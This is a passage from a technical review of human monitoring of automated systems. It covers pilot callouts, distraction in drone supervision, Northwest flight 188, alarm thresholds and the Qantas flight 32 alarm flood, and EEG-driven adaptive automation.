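The second study measured what pilots missed while monitoring, a duty that airlines assigned to one pilot after the crash of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 in 1972. That flight's crew were working on a landing-gear light with a burned-out bulb and did not notice their aircraft descending into the Everglades. The monitoring pilot makes a callout, a short spoken announcement, as the aircraft approaches or leaves an assigned altitude.

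In a simulator, sixteen 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours each, missed 35 of 142 callouts (25%). Only one pilot made all nine. Casner and Schooler found no decline in performance from the first callout of a flight segment to the last. The segments averaged only 16.5 minutes, but in laboratory studies most of the vigilance decrement appears within the first 15, so some decline should have been visible.

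Other work was the clearest cause of missed callouts. When a callout was due while the monitoring pilot was talking or setting up equipment, the pilot made it 42% of the time (11 of 26), compared with 82% (93 of 113) when the pilot had nothing else to do. The other work was part of their job, such as answering controllers, operating the aircraft's systems or helping the colleague who was flying. The pilots did not appear to schedule it around the callouts.

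Yet the same work kept pilots' minds on the flight. They reported unrelated thoughts in about 10% of answers when they were busy and 43% when they were not. This is a problem for designers, because the activity that prevents mind wandering also causes missed callouts. Of the 35 missed callouts, the researchers linked nine to other work, eight to unrelated thoughts and six to both, and left the other twelve unexplained.

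The timing of the pilots' mind wandering mattered as much as its frequency. During the approach, air traffic control gave one height at a time and the pilots had gaps between callouts. They fitted 32 of their 38 unrelated thoughts into those gaps, with little sign of harm. During the arrival, a callout was pending about 69% of the times the experimenter asked pilots what they were thinking. When asked just after a callout fell due in this phase, pilots who reported an unrelated thought had made the callout 68% of the time, compared with 91% for those who were thinking about the flight.

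Responsibility also seemed to affect attention. With the highest degree of automation, both pilots mostly watched a computer fly the aircraft, but the same people reported unrelated thoughts in 41% of answers when they had the monitoring role and 21% when they had the flying role.

In *Mission Impossible?* (Leachman, 2015), a university news release, Casner calls monitoring "a job for a robot, not a human being". He is probably right about altitude callouts, which a computer can make reliably. But automating them replaces one monitoring task with another, because someone must still notice when the computer is wrong. Bainbridge raised the same objection to relying on alarms.

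### Four hours with four drones

Some researchers have suggested that operators might manage distraction instead of trying to eliminate it. The idea comes largely from an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013) report in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*. Hart's thesis, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (2010), which Cummings supervised, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment.

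Each participant spent four hours supervising four simulated vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. The software assigned the vehicles and prompted participants to decide on a new plan only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants sat in groups of three in a mock control room, where they had internet access, magazines, snacks and each other's company. The researchers tested 39 people, but software failures left 30 with complete data. They used video to classify each moment as directed attention, divided attention (such as eating while watching the screen) or distraction.

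Participants spent almost half the time distracted. The best performer concentrated on the screen for 75% of the time. The second-best scored only 1% lower, although he was distracted for almost a third of the session (the 2013 paper's figure) or 37% of it (Hart's). He argued about politics with another participant for about two hours, but turned back to his screen about 42 times an hour. Whenever he did, the other participant turned to a project on her own laptop, and she was not among the top performers.

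In Hart's data, the participants who did best at destroying hostile targets were distracted 41% of the time, compared with 45% for the middle group and 56% for the weakest. These results do not support, as a general claim, the MIT News report that operators performed better "with a little distraction". Distraction among the eight top performers ranged from 12% to 70%, so they had no common level of distraction.

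The evidence that switching back and forth helped comes mainly from one man, whom the researchers singled out after seeing his score. They did not assign anyone to switch or to concentrate, and he might have done as well or better without the argument. Because the eight people were chosen for their high scores, their results can show that distraction did not rule out good performance on this task, but not that it improved performance or that other people could copy the method.

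Participants also made work for themselves, staying busy for about 11% of the session whether the software prompted them every 10 or 30 minutes. This was well above what the task required. Extra activity was associated with better searching and destroying but worse tracking, which the software did best without intervention. Each additional percentage point of busy time was associated with a fall of about 0.64 points in the share of available time that the vehicles tracked their targets. Operators who intervene to stay engaged can therefore disrupt work that the software was doing well.

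### Taking a turn at the controls

The most direct remedy is to give the operator some of the work back. *Sustaining attention under monitoring conditions*, a conference abstract, describes a simple laboratory version of this, in which dots move towards an obstacle on a screen and the computer deflects some of them automatically. Participants' performance held up over time when they had to deflect 50% of the dots themselves, but dropped sharply when they had to deflect only 6%.

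That result supports periodic manual control, but few operators of real systems would accept handling half the events by hand, which is far more than an airline pilot or plant operator normally does. We also can't tell from the two figures how little manual work would be enough. A task with dots carries none of the risk of flying an airliner by hand in busy airspace. Manual flying also keeps skills from fading, so a designer might schedule it for that reason and treat any gain in attention as a bonus.

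Under the same automation, pilots reported half as many unrelated thoughts in the flying role as in the monitoring role, so regularly swapping roles might help even without more manual control. Casner and Schooler did not test such swaps. Pilots who selected each altitude themselves thought less about the rest of the flight while doing so, so turns at manual control belong in periods with little else to plan.

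### Checks and callouts

Required checks are easy to introduce and audit, but their effect is limited. The pilots already had a formal duty to watch the aircraft's height and still missed a quarter of the callouts. More checks would give them more to remember while they answered the radio. Casner and Schooler also mention earlier work in which the designers of electronic checklists found that automating part of the monitoring might further reduce pilots' involvement.

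A check is more useful if the operator has to understand the situation to complete it. Asking a pilot to confirm the present fuel quantity is little better than the log-keeping that Bainbridge criticised, while asking how much fuel will remain at the next diversion airfield makes the pilot think about the flight. Such a question also takes longer to answer, so it should come in a gap like those between height changes on the approach. A computer that asks one just before a callout is due adds to the competing demands that made pilots miss callouts.

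### Side tasks and Northwest flight 188

People will not stare at an uneventful display for hours, so it is realistic to permit a side task, which may also help them stay awake. Buckley (2016) compared a tracking task alone with the same kind of task plus a second one. Microsleeps, in which a person briefly falls asleep, became more frequent over time with tracking alone but not with both tasks. However, people doing both tasks had more lapses of attention while awake. A side task can thus replace one kind of failure with the other, and which is worse depends on how sleepy the operator is.

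A side task can distract a crew for a long time, as it did on Northwest Airlines flight 188. On 21 October 2009, the Airbus A320 was cruising at 37,000 feet from San Diego to Minneapolis with 144 passengers. According to the *Aviation Investigation Final Report* from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, a controller told the crew to change radio frequency. The first officer read the new frequency back correctly, but the crew never called on it and did not communicate with air traffic control for about 1 hour and 17 minutes.

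Two airline pilots who flew more than 100 miles past Minneapolis said they had been awake. MPR News' *Pilots who overshot MSP airport were using laptops* (2009) reports that both had laptops out while the first officer explained the airline's new crew-scheduling procedures to the captain. According to the trade publication AIN (2009), they told investigators that they heard conversation on the radio but did not follow it, and neither noticed messages from the company's dispatchers.

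A flight attendant asked the Northwest pilots when they would land, and the captain then looked at his display and realised that they had passed their destination, according to AVweb's *NTSB: Northwest Pilots Distracted By Laptops*. They contacted controllers, turned back and landed safely. The NTSB found that the cause was a conversation unrelated to operating the aircraft, as quoted in FlightSource's *NTSB Says Northwest Pilots’ Distraction Led to Overflight of Minneapolis* (2010).

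Several features made this side task dangerous. It occupied both pilots at once, so neither was free to notice that the other had stopped monitoring. They were solving a problem together, each explanation led to another question, and the task had no natural end. Nothing required either pilot to look up at intervals, as the man in the drone experiment did even during an argument. The signals that reached the cockpit were also easy to ignore, because radio chatter is normal and a text message is easier to leave unanswered than a colleague's direct question.

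Banning laptops was not enough, as Delta, the airline's new owner, said its policy already strictly prohibited using them on the flight deck. Controllers also reacted slowly. AVweb's *NTSB Finds Communications Breakdown In Northwest Overflight* reports the NTSB's view that they may have grown complacent because short losses of radio contact are fairly common. The incident shows that two qualified pilots can stay absorbed for over an hour without either of them sensing that anything is wrong. It doesn't show how often side tasks do harm, because nobody counts the flights on which pilots discuss their rosters and land as planned.

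### Prompts to look up

If the second-best drone operator did well by returning regularly to his screen, automated alerts might prompt others to do the same. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tested this on nine students in a similar simulation. Each student completed two four-hour sessions, one with doorbell-like chimes that became more and less frequent in a repeating cycle.

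The chimes had no overall benefit. Average scores were slightly lower with them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some students were already working at the screen when a chime sounded and could not tell what they were meant to do. This group was also unusually attentive, spending only 12% of the time distracted, so there was little distraction for the chimes to reduce.

Mkrtchyan and colleagues suggest that the chimes helped the most distracted student, whose attention rose and fell with the frequency of the chimes. He scored above the group's average with chimes and below it without them. But his own score was lower in the session with chimes, which was also his first. This is too little evidence to recommend the method. A prompt that depended on what the operator was doing might avoid interrupting attentive operators, but it would require a way to measure attention,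 such as the sensors covered in later sections.

### Breaks and conversation

The oldest evidence supports breaks. In Mackworth's original experiments, a half-hour break or even a telephone call restored detection. Telling people how they were doing also restored it, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. Klein and Feltmate also describe a 1958 experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced missed signals and the slowing of reactions. These experiments used simple laboratory monitoring tasks, and Klein and Feltmate's review still relies on studies from the 1940s and 1950s for the effect of interruptions.

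Shorter watches need more staff, and information can be lost at each handover. The captain of flight 447, for example, went to rest without leaving instructions for crossing the storms. Incoming operators also need time to build a picture of the system, which Bainbridge's plant operators did before their shifts. Shorter watches would not have prevented many of the missed callouts either, because the pilots' minds wandered from the beginning of each segment. Shorter watches suit baggage screening or radar monitoring, where performance falls steadily with time, better than a varied job such as flying.

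Casner reported in 2006 that even routine talk between pilots about where they were and where they were going was enough to reverse the loss of awareness that came with a moving-map display. The subject matters, however. Casner and Schooler cite evidence that talking or listening can make people look at something without seeing it, and the talk on flight 188 drew both pilots' attention away from the aircraft. A brief exchange about the next part of the route draws attention back to the flight, because neither pilot can take part without thinking about it. This requires two people, which is partly why boredom is a concern in the European study of leaving one pilot alone in cruise.

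### Choosing a remedy and making it stop

The experiments do not show which remedies work best overall, so a designer has to start from how operators of the particular system fail. A workable procedure has four steps.

1. Record when operators miss things during long, uneventful sessions. If misses increase with time on watch, use breaks or shorter watches. If they cluster when operators are busy, remove or reschedule work before adding any checks. If they happen when operators have nothing to do, try manual turns, talk about the task or a limited side task. If operators check less and less after months without a fault, require checks that compare the machine with an independent source.
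2. Work out how long the operator may safely look away. If looks are T seconds apart and the operator needs R seconds to understand a problem and act, the response may take up to T + R seconds. With 120 seconds available and R = 40, looks must be no more than 80 seconds apart. The arguing drone operator averaged 86 seconds, which would be too long, and an average also hides the longest gaps.
3. Identify what the remedy displaces. It might be a callout, a radio message or, as in the drone experiment, work that the automation does better undisturbed.
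4. Test the remedy by starting an emergency in the middle of it. A trial that measures only alertness in quiet periods would miss the harm that the remedy can do once something happens.

Each remedy also needs a rule for when to stop it. The rules below follow from the failures described above, but the experiments did not test them. In the chime experiment, for example, the researchers scheduled the chimes in advance, regardless of what was happening in the mission.

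| Remedy | What must happen when an event begins |
|---|---|
| Manual turns | The system starts no new turn. An operator who already has control keeps it until they deliberately give it back. |
| Required checks | The system withdraws unanswered questions and reminders, and restores them only after the event. Callouts that the event itself requires continue. |
| Side tasks | The task disappears from the screen without asking the operator to save or finish anything. Only one member of a crew may have a side task at a time. |
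| Prompts to look up | They fall silent as soon as an alarm sounds or the operator starts to act. |
| Shorter watches | Nobody changes over. The relief helps, and the outgoing operator stays until the system is stable. |
| Conversation | Either person can end it with one agreed word, after which they speak only about the event. |

These rules work only if something signals that the event has begun. An alarm can do this for a fault the designers foresaw, and can clear a side task from the screen at the same time. A slow problem, such as ice building up on a wing while the autopilot compensates, may not trigger an alarm for several minutes. Until then, the operator has to rely on their own regular checks, so even a permitted side task must leave time for those checks.

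## Designing alerts that inform without overwhelming

Getting operators to stop a side task is the easiest part of alerting them. They still have to learn what is wrong and what to do about it, often while other alarms are sounding. Designers therefore have to decide which faults deserve an interruption, how strong each interruption should be, and which messages can wait.

### What an alert has to do

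In *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures*, a review of research on alerts written for the US aviation regulator, Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023) adopt Mumaw's idea that an alert exists to produce the right response to a hazard. The operator has to notice that something has changed, understand the change, and then choose actions, put them in order and carry them out. A bell helps only with noticing. A red light labelled "engine fire" also names the problem, and a checklist beside it gives the first action. On flight 447 the pilots noticed the autopilot disconnection at once, but no message named the blocked probes.

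An alert has to get operators' attention and tell them what is wrong, but these two jobs interfere with each other. A sound strong enough to interrupt a conversation also interrupts a pilot who is halfway through reading the previous message. Manufacturers have not steadily improved at balancing the two. Chandra and colleagues cite data from 2019 in which newer aircraft did not always have more effective alerting systems than older ones.

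### How an Airbus ranks and holds back its messages

Airbus aircraft use a system called ECAM, short for electronic centralised aircraft monitoring. When a reading goes out of limits, ECAM shows a message and a procedure, often with a diagram of the affected system. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates air accidents, explains the A380's version in *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), its report on Qantas flight 32. The A380 sorts faults into three levels:

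| Level | What it means | How it appears | What the crew should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The fault affects the safety of the aircraft | Red, with a warning sound | Respond immediately |
| 2 | Something is abnormal | Amber, with a different sound | Be aware of it, then act |
| 1 | A system has degraded | Amber, without a sound | Be aware of it |

When several faults occur together, ECAM shows the procedure for the most important one first, and Airbus expects the crew to finish it before starting the next. If a more important fault appears in the meantime, its procedure replaces the one on the screen. The pilot who is not flying reads each step aloud, carries it out and marks it complete. After the last procedure, a status page lists the systems that no longer work, any new limits on flying the aircraft and any steps left for the descent or landing.

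ECAM's software divides a flight into 12 phases, from switching on the electrical power to five minutes after the last engine stops. During takeoff and the early climb, it withholds many messages because the pilots need to concentrate on flying.

One drawback of ranking is that a long procedure at the top of the list fills the screen and hides the ones below it, so the crew may not know whether two or fifty more are waiting.

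### Why most alarms for rare faults are false

Suppose a computer checks a component at regular intervals, and a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The alarm sounds for 99% of faults and for 1% of checks without a fault. In a million checks there are 1,000 faults, and the alarm catches 990 of them. The other 999,000 checks produce 9,990 false alarms. Only 990 of the 10,980 alarms are true, or about 9%.

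In general, if p is the share of checks with a fault, H the share of faults that set off the alarm and F the share of fault-free checks that do so, then

share of alarms that are true = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F).

When the hazard is very rare (p is tiny), false alarms far outnumber true ones unless the false-alarm rate, F, is also tiny. Even an excellent detector can therefore be wrong ten out of every eleven times it sounds an alarm.

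The designer can make false alarms rarer by raising the threshold at which the alarm sounds, but it then misses more faults. Signal detection theory, which separates an observer's sensitivity from their threshold, works for machines as well. An alarm with 99% detection and 1% false alarms has a sensitivity (d′) of about 4.65. If the sensitivity stays the same and only the threshold moves, a million checks give these results:

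| Share of fault-free checks that set off the alarm | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 999 | 1 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 1% | 990 | 10 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 941 | 59 | 999 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 825 | 175 | 100 | 89% |

Going from the second row to the third removes nearly 9,000 false alarms but adds 49 missed faults. The next step removes only about 900 false alarms and adds another 116 missed faults. False alarms do more harm than the glance each one takes, because operators who have met many of them respond late or stop responding. This weakens the case for a low threshold, even where a missed fault can kill. When missed faults make operators doubt that the alarm will sound, they keep checking the readings themselves, which takes attention from their other work.

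Adding a second, independent detector works better than raising the threshold. If each detector catches 99% of faults and the alarm sounds only when both agree, the alarm catches about 980 of 1,000 faults and gives about 100 false alarms in a million checks. About 91% of its alarms are then true, and it misses 20 faults, compared with 175 at the higher threshold. These figures assume that the two detectors fail for unrelated reasons, but two identical probes in the same cloud of ice crystals can agree and both be wrong.

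### Alarms that people do not hear

Operators may not respond even to a true alarm. *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* gives two common explanations from studies of pilots. False alarms can lead pilots to mistrust later ones. Harsh sounds also raise stress, and many pilots immediately look for a way to silence the noise instead of working out what it means. The paper adds a third explanation, inattentional deafness, in which a person busy with one task may not register a sound even though their ears work normally.

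*The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness* reports an experiment that measured inattentional deafness in 20 people who guided simulated aircraft while responding to alarm tones. The researchers varied how much each person had to think by changing the number of aircraft they guided, and how much they had to look by changing the number of other aircraft they monitored at the edge of the display.

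| Condition | Alarms missed |
|---|---|
| Listening for alarms only | 2% |
| Guiding fewer aircraft | 29% |
| Guiding more aircraft | 46% |

The number of aircraft to monitor made no significant difference. Pupil width is a common sign of mental effort, and its value just before the tone helped predict whether a person would miss it. If these rates held in a cockpit, an alarm that detected 99% of faults would get a busy pilot's attention for only about 53% of them. Pilots may well notice a larger share of real alarms, because a laboratory tone has no flashing light beside it and nobody's life depends on it. However, *Improving auditory alarm sensitivity during simulated aeronautical decision-making* reports that researchers have found the effect in real flight as well as in simulators.

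Attention also narrows within what people see. *The unnoticed zoo*, a paper on sounds that listeners miss in music, describes an experiment by the psychologist Nilli Lavie in which people identified a target letter while another letter appeared off to the side. The side letter affected them when the target appeared alone, but not when it appeared among five other letters. In a later experiment, 21 of 28 people noticed a brief, unexpected tone during an easy visual task, but only seven did during a hard one. Another team then ran four experiments with listening tasks and did not find the effect.

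Demanding mental work clearly made people miss alarms in the aircraft-guiding experiment, but it is uncertain whether a crowded display does. Relieving pilots of a calculation may therefore do more to help them hear alarms than tidying the screen.

### Alarms peak when the operator is busiest

David Woods, who studied how people handle faults in cockpits, control rooms and operating theatres, treated an alarm as an attempt to direct someone else's attention. A colleague who wants to interrupt can see that you are busy and wait, or tell you enough in a few words for you to judge whether to stop. Most alarms do neither, so the operator has to stop and read the message to find out whether it justified the interruption.

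Alert design matters most during a fault, because one failure disturbs other systems and each disturbance can trigger its own alarm. Alarms therefore peak just when the operator is trying to keep the process stable, find the cause and correct it. Woods favours signals that operators can notice without interrupting their work, and that carry enough information for them to decide whether to switch tasks.

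Stanton et al., in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, cite a 1992 estimate that a major incident in a nuclear power station may produce 50 to 300 alarms a minute, or up to five a second. Designers create some of the problem long before an incident by using alarms to report ordinary changes of status or by leaving them standing on the panel.

### The flood on Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010, Qantas flight 32 left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people on board. About four minutes after takeoff, a turbine disc burst in one of the A380's four engines. Fragments pierced the left wing and belly and damaged about 650 wires. The crew lost all or part of the hydraulics, electrical power, brakes, fuel system and flight controls.

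The voice recorder kept only about the last two hours of sound. One engine would not shut down after landing, so the recorder kept running and recorded over the sound of the emergency. The ATSB rebuilt the sequence from other data stored on board and from the pilots' memories.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:01:08 | The first message appears: an overheating turbine in engine 2. The disc bursts about three seconds later. |
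| 02:01:30 | Nearly all the warnings reset, then come back 27 seconds later. |
| 02:09:56 | The crew begin checking the engine and hydraulic displays to decide whether they can trust the messages. |
| 02:18:05 | The aircraft enters a holding pattern. |
| 02:23–02:32 | The fuel display stays on the screen for eight minutes while the crew try to understand it. |
| 02:37:31 | The crew reach the end of the message list and start reviewing the status page. |
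| 03:46:47 | The aircraft lands. Nobody on board is hurt. |

The captain, Richard de Crespigny, says in an interview published by Shorrock (2019) in *QF32* that 40 checklists queued up within the first second and another 60 over the next few minutes. The crew did about 100 in the air and some 20 more on the ground, whereas a pilot in a simulator session might do four.

According to the ATSB, the initial procedures took about 50 minutes. If the crew did most of the hundred checklists in that time, each took roughly half a minute, so the warnings from the first second alone would have taken about twenty minutes to work through. Every new warning also set off the light and the sound. De Crespigny says the alarm kept coming back after the crew cancelled it, and that he eventually no longer understood the aircraft's condition.

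Some of the messages were repeats. When the pilots reset the computer that manages the fuel, procedures they had already completed returned to the list. A notice about low oil in the failed engine also kept reappearing. Meanwhile, cabin crew who could see the damaged wing tried to call the cockpit, but the pilots did not respond.

### What made the flood manageable

The captain dealt with the aircraft before the messages. He set the autopilot to hold height and heading, found that the automatic thrust had failed, and adjusted the speed by hand. He then told the first officer to start the checklists, by his account 20 to 30 seconds after the explosion. The autopilot still worked, so he could fly with little effort while the first officer read.

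Five pilots were in the cockpit because two senior captains were on board for a check flight. The second officer walked back to look at the wing, and a passenger who was also a Qantas pilot pointed out the fuel leak on the tail camera picture. Other pilots spoke to the passengers and worked out the landing distance. Flight Safety Australia's *QF32 and the black swan* (2016) quotes de Crespigny's standing order for the pilots in the rear seats: "If we are all up front looking down, you look up."

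The aircraft was controllable and had enough fuel, so the crew also gave themselves more time by asking controllers for about 30 minutes in a holding pattern, close enough to return to the airport. They kept reviewing this decision and the fuel.

Damage on the left side should have affected only one hydraulic system, but warnings also appeared for the other. After comparing the warnings with the system displays, the crew decided that ECAM was probably working. They followed its procedures, except that they refused to transfer any more fuel because they did not know which fuel tanks and pipes were intact.

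De Crespigny finally stopped trying to track what had failed and asked what still worked. He needed fuel, wings, flight controls, wheels and brakes, a much shorter list. He credits the idea to the NASA flight director Gene Kranz, who did the same during the Apollo 13 emergency. According to Flight Safety Australia, he believes it sharply reduced the crew's stress. This is one captain's recollection, but designers could apply it by displaying the remaining capabilities, so that a crew would not have to build that list in their heads.

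De Crespigny, the captain, says he learned months later that most of the hydraulic and brake warnings had been wrong, but Airbus, the manufacturer, told the ATSB that every message reflected a real condition of the aircraft. They may disagree partly about what counts as a condition. According to de Crespigny, the system often could not distinguish a missing signal from a reading of zero. A severed wire is real damage, but a pilot could mistake the missing signal for lost pressure, so an alert should show when a reading is missing.

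### How far the success can be generalised

The trained crew of Flight 32 worked through about a hundred checklists, but this doesn't show that a hundred is acceptable. They had clear weather, a working autopilot, and more than 72,000 flying hours between the five pilots. The ATSB's view, which can't be tested, was that the captain and first officer would probably have coped without the other three, though they might have stayed in the air longer or dropped less important tasks.

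Time made the largest difference. The crew had an hour and 50 minutes, whereas flight 447 hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after its autopilot disconnected. A method of sorting messages that takes half an hour could not have helped flight 447's crew. Qantas flight 72, an Airbus on which a unit supplying flight data failed in 2008, falls between the two. Code7700's *Case Study Qantas 72* recounts that the autopilot disconnected and the captain took manual control. Within five seconds, caution messages began to appear, each with a chime, so the captain had to fly by hand while the chimes sounded.

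Chandra and colleagues studied both Qantas flights and three other accidents. They concluded that experienced crews made well-timed decisions and that time pressure and workload also shaped how crews responded. The regulator chose the five cases, and the researchers call their inferences somewhat speculative. Outside aviation, Shorrock lists the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven and the 1996 Channel Tunnel fire among accidents that involved alarm handling. Shorrock also reports that British investigations have found serious deficiencies in alarm handling, so a designer who considers only flight 32 would underestimate the danger of an alarm flood.

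### Ways to reduce the load, and how each can fail

*Suppression by flight phase* withholds messages when the crew are too busy to attend to them. It fails when a withheld message matters or when the software misidentifies the phase. On flight 32, the brakes on the left wing's landing gear had lost pressure, and the phase logic withheld the alert. This did no evident harm, because the crew knew from other messages that their braking was reduced. After they stopped, an engine that would not shut down kept the software from reaching its final phase, so messages that should have appeared stayed hidden. A silent list of withheld messages would let a crew check them without being interrupted.

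*Graded likelihood alarms* have more than one strength, such as a quiet "possible" and a loud "likely". They don't remove the problem of choosing a threshold, because the quiet alarm can be wrong so often that operators ignore it. In the table of thresholds above, suppose the loud alarm uses the strictest threshold and the quiet one covers everything between that and the 1% threshold. The loud alarm catches 825 of the 1,000 faults and is right 89% of the time. The quiet one adds 165 faults and 9,890 false alarms, so it is right less than 2% of the time. Operators will soon learn to ignore it, and the loud alarm won't signal those 165 faults. Grading helps if the quiet alarm prompts an easy check at a convenient moment, but it does little if the fault needs a quick response.

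*Grouping by cause* replaces many symptoms with one message. On flight 447, a message naming the blocked probes would have spared the crew a list of consequences. But grouping works only for causes the designer foresaw, and a wrong diagnosis could hide a second, unrelated fault. No message could have described the damage to flight 32, where fragments cut two separate bundles of wires at once. According to de Crespigny, ECAM is generally designed to handle only the first layer of a failure. It did not predict whether the damaged flight controls and growing fuel imbalance together would leave the aircraft controllable at landing speed. Grouped messages should therefore let the crew open a list of the individual symptoms.

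When a screen is crowded, alerts can use sound or touch instead. A pilot can hear an alarm while looking elsewhere, and many airliners shake the control column as they approach a stall. Too many alerts can overload these senses as well. A vibration also carries little information, and a pilot may confuse it with the shaking of the aircraft itself, so touch suits one or two urgent messages with a single obvious response.

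*Removing information from the display* takes away whatever is holding the operator's attention. Permanently blanking the flight director's bars on flight 447 would have removed a command to climb. But the operator may need the removed information. Flight 32's crew used the engine and hydraulic displays to decide whether to believe the warnings. If the system had cleared those pages to reduce clutter, the crew would have had nothing to check the warnings against. Removal is safest for information that is known to be invalid, and the display should show that something is missing.

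De Crespigny's own proposals are more modest. QF32.aero's *Technical Lessons from QF32* (2015) lists a counter showing how many checklists are still pending, which Airbus has since provided on the A350, and alarms that become progressively less insistent. The counter is a very small addition and would help a crew decide whether to finish the checklists or land. Quieter alarms need more care, because the fortieth message may be the most important. A sensible version would soften repeated alarms and those for faults of equal or lower rank, but keep a new red warning at full strength.

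### What the certification rules ask for

The main US rule on alerts in large airliners is section 25.1322 of the federal regulations, in its 2010 version. The European rule closely matches it. Under the US rule, alerts must let the crew identify the problem and determine what to do, if anything. Alerts fall into three categories: warnings need an immediate response, cautions need immediate awareness and a later response, and advisories need awareness and perhaps a later response. Warnings are red, and cautions are amber or yellow.

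Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses. The crew must be able to acknowledge and silence each one, unless it has to be continuous. Manufacturers must design the system to minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts. As Chandra and colleagues note, the regulator's circular describes one acceptable way to comply and is not mandatory.

These requirements cover most of what a single alert has to do. The rule also requires that alerts remain easy to detect and understand when several appear together, but it sets no limit on their number or rate. Silencing each alert separately also helps little when the next one sounds a moment later. A manufacturer can show compliance only for the combinations of failures it thinks to test. Chandra and colleagues cite an industry and government working group's finding that highly integrated avionics make it harder to test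 every combination or to write the procedures pilots might need.

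## Measuring the operator's state and adjusting the automation

Most alarms sound the same whether the operator is idle or overwhelmed. Some researchers want machines to measure how well the operator is coping and adjust accordingly. This is one form of *adaptive automation*, which changes how much it does according to the operator's state or the situation.

The measurement and the adjustment form a closed loop. Sensors record signals such as the operator's brain waves or gaze, and a computer infers boredom or overload from them. It then gives a bored operator more work or takes work away from an overloaded one. The sensors pick up the resulting change in the operator's state, and the cycle repeats.

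Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, considered three simpler triggers for adjusting the automation: events outside the aircraft, the aircraft's own limits and the pilot's performance. Only the last reflects how the pilot is coping, but designers cannot define good performance in advance for situations they have not foreseen. Someone supervising automation also does very little that a computer could score, whereas their brain and heart produce signals all the time.

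### The engagement index

The best-known loop uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The recording mixes slow and fast waves, and the power in a frequency band measures how strong the waves in that band are. Theta waves run at about 4 to 8 cycles a second, alpha waves at 8 to 13 and beta waves at 13 to 22. Beta power tends to be higher when people are alert and working, and alpha and theta power when they are relaxed or drowsy. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, combined the three:

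engagement index = beta power / (alpha power + theta power).

Suppose an operator starts a shift with a beta power of 12, an alpha power of 10 and a theta power of 14. The index is 12 / (10 + 14) = 0.50. An hour later the values are 8, 12 and 20, and the index is 8 / (12 + 20) = 0.25. Beta power has fallen by only a third, but the index has halved because the slower alpha and theta waves have also grown stronger.

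Pope and colleagues chose this formula by testing four candidates in a working loop. Under negative feedback, the system gave people more manual work when the index fell, which should raise the index and keep the loop stable. Under positive feedback, it gave them more automation when the index fell, which should make the loop unstable. This index showed the two patterns best. The test is good evidence that the index responds to the amount of manual work, but it doesn't show that a person with a high index is ready for a failure.

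Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, used the index to decide who steered in a simulated flying task. Their loop worked like this:

1. Four electrodes recorded the EEG 200 times a second, and software discarded stretches that appeared to be contaminated.
2. The computer calculated the index over the latest 20 seconds and updated it every 2 seconds. It multiplied the result by 20, so 0.50 and 0.25 would appear as 10 and 5.
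3. It compared the result with the person's own average from a 20-minute practice session.
4. When the index fell, the person had to steer by hand. When it rose, the computer steered.

### Why the switch needs a delay

Suppose the computer steers whenever the index is above 0.40, and five successive readings are 0.42, 0.38, 0.41, 0.39 and 0.42. Control switches between the pilot and the computer four times in eight seconds. The loop tends to cause this switching, because the index rises when the pilot steers and falls when the computer takes over. Scallen and colleagues warned that this oscillation could badly damage performance, or annoy pilots so much that they switched the system off. In Bailey's experiment, the computer steered for an average of only 10 seconds at a time.

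One remedy is to use two thresholds and a minimum time between changes. The computer might give steering back only below 0.30, take it over only above 0.45, and keep each setting for at least a minute. The five readings above would then cause no change, but the computer would still give steering back after a lasting fall to 0.25.

Averaging the index and waiting to confirm a fall slow the computer's response. Suppose the index drops suddenly from 0.50 to 0.25 and the computer averages it over the latest 20 seconds. After *t* seconds the average is 0.50 − 0.0125*t*, which reaches 0.30 after 16 seconds. If the computer waits another 20 seconds to confirm the fall, it acts 36 seconds after the drop. On flight 447, only 46 seconds passed between the autopilot's disconnection and the long stall warning. A loop this slow may help when attention drifts over quiet hours, but it can do little at the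 start of an emergency.

Nobody has established how long each setting should last. Scallen and colleagues had six pilots steer, manage fuel and watch gauges while the steering switched between manual and automatic every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, regardless of the pilots' state. Steering errors were larger with 60-second periods than with 15-second ones. They did not differ in the first 15 seconds after each return to manual control, so the extra error must have built up later in the longer periods. Period length did not significantly affect fuel management or gauge watching. The researchers still concluded that very short cycles disrupt work on several tasks at once. That is plausible, but these measurements give it little support, and a designer would have to find the right minimum period by testing with the system's own operators.

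### Does it matter when the help arrives?

Adaptive automation is meant to help operators at the right moment, and Bailey and colleagues tested this unusually directly. Their participants steered, balanced fuel between tanks and watched an automated system for failures in three 15-minute trials. After each trial, the screen went blank and participants had to report what five of the surrounding displays had shown.

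In the first experiment, half the participants' brain waves determined when steering switched between them and the computer. Each of the others received the same sequence of switches as someone in the first group. Both groups got the same amount of help, but only the first got it in response to their own state. In the second experiment, half the participants pressed a key whenever they wanted the computer to steer for 10 seconds, and the others received the same switches without choosing them. Each experiment had 40 students, and the researchers analysed data from 36 of them.

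| What controlled the steering | Failures detected | Displays recalled | Fuel error | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's own brain waves | 87% | 68% | 160 | 58.6 |
| Another participant's brain waves | 77% | 61% | 146 | 63.3 |
| The participant's own key presses | 89% | 64% | 183 | 73.5 |
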